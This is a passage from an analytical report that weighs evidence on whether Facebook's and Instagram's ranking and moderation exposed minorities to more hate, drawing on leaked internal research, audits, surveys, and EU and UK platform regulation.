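Unlike the Instagram test accounts of 2026, the account did not have to search for anything or open hostile posts. The test had no comparison account, and while it ran, militants in Kashmir killed more than 40 Indian soldiers and brought India close to war with Pakistan. The employee acknowledged that these weeks were not typical, but thought they showed how such content "could totally take over" in a crisis. Facebook said the test had led to "deeper, more rigorous analysis" of its recommendations and to changes in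 its products.

The test shows that Facebook recommended groups containing a lot of anti-Muslim material. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of how the feed ordered posts, because a chronological feed would also have contained those groups' posts once the account had joined them. To measure the effect of ordering, the employee would have needed to compare the account's feed with everything its groups had posted.

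Beecham and Carter (2021) report in *Four times Facebook ignored its own research showing its platforms spread hate*, for Media Matters, that a 2016 internal presentation attributed 64% of all extremist-group joins to Facebook's recommendation tools. This would show a bias towards extremism only if recommendations accounted for a smaller share of joins to ordinary groups, such as gardening groups. If the share was the same, the tools were promoting groups in general.

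### Hate detection that missed the worst attacks

Facebook's research on hate speech addressed minorities much more directly than its research on ranking did. A team spent two years on what it called the "worst of the worst" project, which Dwoskin, Tiku and Timberg described in The Washington Post in November 2021. In 2019 the team asked more than 10,000 users to rate 75 examples of hate speech. Of the ten users rated worst, five attacked Black people and two attacked LGBTQ people. The others were violent comments about women, Mexicans and white people. White conservatives the researchers visited in the American South largely agreed with these ratings.

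According to a document from April 2020, about 90% of the hate speech subject to removal on Facebook expressed contempt or disgust for white people and men. Facebook's software was good at catching common, milder insults such as "men are pigs". The company did not let it delete many slurs automatically, because the software couldn't detect when members of a group were using a slur among themselves. Yet 55% of the content that users reported as most harmful attacked four groups: Black people, Muslims, Jews and LGBTQ people.

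In 2019 Facebook said publicly that its software caught more than 80% of hate speech before anyone reported it. That percentage covered only the hate speech Facebook acted on, so it left out posts that neither the software nor users found. It could therefore be high even if the worst attacks stayed up.

The researchers proposed limiting automatic removal to attacks on five groups: Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ people, and people of more than one race. The plan would still have deleted direct threats against anyone. Senior executives rejected most of it in early 2020. Some of their reasons were political, including a warning that "conservative partners" might object. Others concerned the plan's effects, since it would have ended the automatic deletion of attacks on women and Mexicans.

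Stone said that Facebook had carried out parts of the project, and that the full plan would have meant fewer automated removals of hate speech, such as statements that women are inferior or expressions of contempt for multiracial people. The Post, however, lists multiracial people among the groups the plan would have protected. Facebook did stop automatically removing comments about white people, men and Americans. *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments* (Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly, 2020) had reported this overhaul in its early stages.

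All of this evidence is about moderation, and it shows that an apparently neutral system left minorities less protected and that Facebook knew it. Racist posts that the software missed could have appeared in any feed, ranked or chronological. The failure could also affect ranking, because a platform can't demote posts for hate it hasn't recognised.

Facebook's research also bears on the worry that a platform might not notice if members of a small group left. An internal study had warned that Black users were "in danger" of leaving because of how Facebook applied its hate speech rules. A report from February 2021 recorded a 2.7% fall in Black monthly users in one month, to 17.3 million adults. Facebook was aware of the problem, but that was not enough to get the original plan approved. Daily Maverick reports an internal finding from August 2020 that 99% of American users who repeatedly posted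 hate speech and regularly shared misinformation were still active.

### What Instagram's users told the company

Instagram surveyed about 238,000 users in the summer of 2021, according to The Record. Arturo Bejar, a former Facebook engineering director who had returned as a consultant, helped create the survey. One question was whether users had seen anyone discriminating against people because of their gender, religion, race, sexual orientation or another part of their identity.

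According to UPI (2023), 26% of users under 16 had a bad experience in the previous week because of hostility based on race, religion or identity. In *Execs ignored the damage Instagram does to teens, Meta whistleblower tells Congress*, Fung adds that these users witnessed hostility towards someone else. Fung also quotes a senator's figure of nearly a third of young teenagers.

The gap between those figures may come from an error in the age breakdown. In the data Bejar first received, only people who had reported a bad experience gave their age. Bejar (2023) warns in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* that the original percentages by age are therefore too high, because they are shares of that group alone. For unwanted sexual advances, the correction lowered the figure for 13- to 15-year-olds from 24.4% to 13%. The press reported the 26% for identity-based hostility alongside the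 corrected 13%, so the 26% has probably been corrected too.

A more famous figure comes from an email in which Bejar told Zuckerberg that 51% of users had had "a bad or harmful experience" in the previous week. Each person surveyed answered questions about five problems chosen at random from 22, according to survey slides that became public as a court exhibit (Instagram, 2024). The 22 included seeing too many advertisements and the app freezing, so the 51% is a poor measure of harm, and especially of hate.

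Meta prefers to publish prevalence, the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. In 2021 it put the prevalence of hate speech on Facebook at 0.03%. Bejar told the US Senate that such figures greatly understate what people experience (*Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*, 2023). Stone replied that the two types of data were different and did not conflict, according to The Hill's *Former Meta staffer’s allegations renew calls for kids online safety bill*.

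Stone has a point about the arithmetic. If 3 in every 10,000 posts are hateful, someone who scrolls past 2,100 posts a week has about a 47% chance of seeing at least one, so a prevalence of 0.03% is compatible with a quarter of teenagers seeing hate every week. But a company that publishes only the prevalence makes the problem sound much rarer than it is for users. Prevalence also leaves out comments such as "Get back to the kitchen", which Bejar's daughter received under a post about cars and which in his view came nowhere near breaking the rules. He points to research from 2018 in which Facebook users rated borderline posts just as harmful as posts that broke the rules.

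Meta's head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, has also questioned surveys in general, calling self-reports "notoriously problematic" in a 2025 deposition, according to Reuters' *Meta survey found 19% of young teen Instagram users saw unwanted nude* (2026). Memory and differing definitions do affect such answers. A company can avoid much of this problem by comparing survey answers from two randomly assigned groups, because both groups will make the same kinds of mistakes.

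In 2021, Instagram compared survey answers from users who had received the safety and well-being changes it made in the first half of the year with answers from a "holdout" group that had not. The sample was large enough to detect differences of one percentage point. People with the changes were less likely to report seeing disturbing violence, but the slides on the results list no significant drop in witnessing discrimination. Instagram may not have compared the groups on discrimination, because it asked the holdout group only about problems its teams were working on.

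The same method would work for ranking. Instagram could remove predicted comments from the score for a random group of users, then ask users inside and outside that group whether they had seen attacks on people's identity. To find out whether minorities benefited, it would also need to know which users belonged to minority groups. The 2021 slides break down the results by age, gender and how much people post, but not by race. Instagram has described a way to collect this information, which could help it understand how ranking affects different communities. It is a voluntary survey run through the polling company YouGov, with answers that are encrypted and not linked to individual accounts.

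### Myanmar and the civil rights audit

Outsiders have also reviewed Facebook's effect on minorities, sometimes at the company's request. In 2017 Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, out of the country. Hatred of the Rohingya had been spreading on Facebook for years. Facebook commissioned the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility to assess its role, published the assessment in November 2018, and agreed that it had not done enough to stop people from using the platform to incite violence. The assessment concentrated on rules, enforcement and Facebook's place in Myanmar's society. It is evidence of failed moderation, but it did not test how much the feed's ranking contributed to the spread of hatred.

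In 2022, Amnesty International argued that Facebook's ranking algorithms had amplified hatred of the Rohingya and so contributed to the atrocities against them. It drew on interviews with Rohingya people and on leaked company documents. In one document, from August 2019, an employee wrote that "virality, recommendations, and optimizing for engagement" were a significant part of why hate speech flourished on the company's platforms.

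That admission is about Facebook in general and comes two years after the army's campaign. The 2018 ranking change also came too late to explain what people saw in 2017, although Facebook was already ranking by engagement. Amnesty had more specific evidence about one video by Wirathu, an anti-Rohingya monk. More than 70% of its views came from Facebook suggesting it to people who had been watching something else, so recommendations did spread that video.

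Nobody has published an estimate of how much less anti-Rohingya content people in Myanmar would have seen in 2017 under a different ranking. A chronological feed might also have carried a great deal of it, because the army ran covert Facebook pages that attacked the Rohingya and few moderators could read Burmese. Amnesty's case that ranking contributed is plausible and partly documented, but the size of the contribution is unknown.

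In the United States, Facebook agreed in 2018 to an independent civil rights audit led by Laura Murphy, a former director at the American Civil Liberties Union. The final report, in July 2020, covered voting, advertising and hate speech, among other subjects. In it, the auditors called some of Facebook's policy decisions a "tremendous setback" for civil rights. They urged Facebook to stop its algorithms from drawing people into extremist echo chambers, but they did not measure how often this happened.

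Facebook also had evidence that the auditors did not see. Dwoskin and colleagues report that the auditors never received the details of the "worst of the worst" research. Murphy says that Facebook told her it did not record which groups hate speech was aimed at, even though its researchers had been counting that. Facebook says it approached the audit with "transparency and openness". Whatever the reason for the omission, auditors can miss the most important findings when they depend on a company to volunteer its data.

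### What European and British law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) is meant to remove that dependence. Its strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year these platforms must assess whether their services spread illegal content or threaten fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination. They must consider how their recommender systems affect those risks and take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. They must also explain the main criteria behind their recommendations and offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling the user. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

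Each year, an independent auditor paid by the platform must check whether the platform has complied with the law. The auditor can demand access to data and premises, and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. The opinion covers the platform's legal duties, and the law does not require the platform or the auditor to publish a figure for how much the feed amplifies hate speech. A platform could in principle satisfy its auditor by documenting a careful process for assessing risk, without anyone comparing the number of racist posts in two versions of its feed.

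The DSA's rules on data access may be more useful for this question. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to ask large platforms for internal data to study these risks. The rules list the results of A/B tests, in which a company tries two versions of a feature on different users, as an example of what researchers can request. A team could ask for existing tests in which a platform changed the weight of replies, along with records of what each group saw. Members of minorities could then judge a sample of the posts. The team would not have to persuade the company to run a new experiment.

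The Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023. In January 2025 it demanded internal documents about X's recommender system and access to some of its technical interfaces. Its first fine against X, €120 million in December 2025, was for misleading blue check marks, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers' access to public data. None of these breaches concerned the ranking of hostile posts. In January 2026 the Commission extended its investigation of the recommender system to cover X's move to one based on Grok, its AI model.

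In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design, including its highly personalised recommendations, broke the DSA. A preliminary finding gives the company a chance to respond before any final decision. This one concerned compulsive use, so even a final decision against TikTok would not establish that its feed favours attacks on minorities.

The UK's Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk that users will encounter illegal content, which includes stirring up hatred over race, religion or sexual orientation. Ofcom, the regulator, sets out in a code of practice how companies can comply. It recommends that platforms facing a significant risk of several kinds of illegal content collect safety data when they test changes to their recommender systems, so that they can see whether a change would expose users to more of that content.

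This measure comes close to requiring the experiment that would settle the question. If X tested a higher weight for replies, for example, it should check whether people in the test saw more illegal hate before it applied the new weight to everyone. But the measure covers only illegal content, and much racist stereotyping is legal. The code doesn't require companies to publish the figures, so the public may never learn the results.

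The Act goes further for children. Platforms that pose a risk to them should keep abusive and hateful content out of their recommendations or make it less prominent, even if it is legal for adults. The Act requires the largest platforms to offer adults optional tools for reducing how much abuse and incitement to hatred they see. Many of the people YouGov interviewed would probably leave such a tool off, because they wanted to know what others were saying about their group.

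### After Meta relaxed its rules

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and allow more speech on subjects such as immigration and gender. Its new rules let users accuse people of "mental illness" or "abnormality" because of their gender or sexual orientation, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Meta said its previous enforcement had removed too many harmless posts, and that it would now use automated detection mainly for serious violations and wait for users to report milder ones.

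User reports are a weak safeguard for the people such posts attack, because few bad experiences are reported. In his 2021 email, Bejar told Zuckerberg that only 1% of users with a bad experience reported it, and that Instagram removed the content in 2% of reported cases. That is two removals for every 10,000 bad experiences. Many of those experiences broke no rule, so even perfect enforcement would not have removed everything.

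Most research on the effects of Meta's new rules has come from campaign groups. In a survey published by GLAAD, 72% of respondents said they saw more hate aimed at protected groups, and 92% felt less protected. Similar shares of LGBTQ people (75%), women (76%) and people of colour (78%) thought harmful content had increased. 404 Media reports that the average respondent was 50, much older than the young people who complain most about feeds. One question was how well respondents felt that "Meta's new policy changes" protected them, which reminded them of the changes and prompted them to judge their effect.

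Only 66% of respondents said they had witnessed harmful content on Meta's platforms. If everyone answered both questions, at least 6% reported an increase in hate without having witnessed any harmful content. Some may have been describing what they had heard from friends or read in the news. The survey is good evidence that many respondents felt less safe, but it has no measurement from before the change.

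ADL's *How Meta's Content Moderation Practices Risk Turning Instagram into a Hub* attributes a dramatic increase in antisemitism and extremism on Meta's platforms to the new policies, at least for some groups. According to Israel National News, 93% of the hateful and extremist content that ADL reported to Instagram stayed up. Instagram said it lacked the capacity to review 20 of the reports. This is direct evidence of weak enforcement, but the removal rate alone doesn't show that enforcement was better in 2024 or how many people saw the posts.

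The January 2025 changes may also have affected ranking. If the Nexus Project is right that Meta stopped demoting posts it only suspected of breaking the rules, those posts would have risen in people's feeds even if their number stayed the same. A moderation decision would then have changed the ranking without giving engagement more weight. An outside count of hostile posts before and after January 2025 could not separate the effects of ranking from those of moderation.

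Meta says that the prevalence of rule-breaking hate has stayed consistent since 2025. But when a company permits something it used to ban, those posts stop counting as violations. If 10 of every 100,000 views were of hateful posts that broke the old rules, and the new rules permitted the posts in 4 of those views, the published prevalence would fall by 40% even if nobody's feed had changed. If posts that were still banned then became more common, the figure could return to its original level without revealing the increase. Meta could avoid this problem by having raters apply the 2024 rules to a random sample of current views and publishing the result alongside its usual figure.
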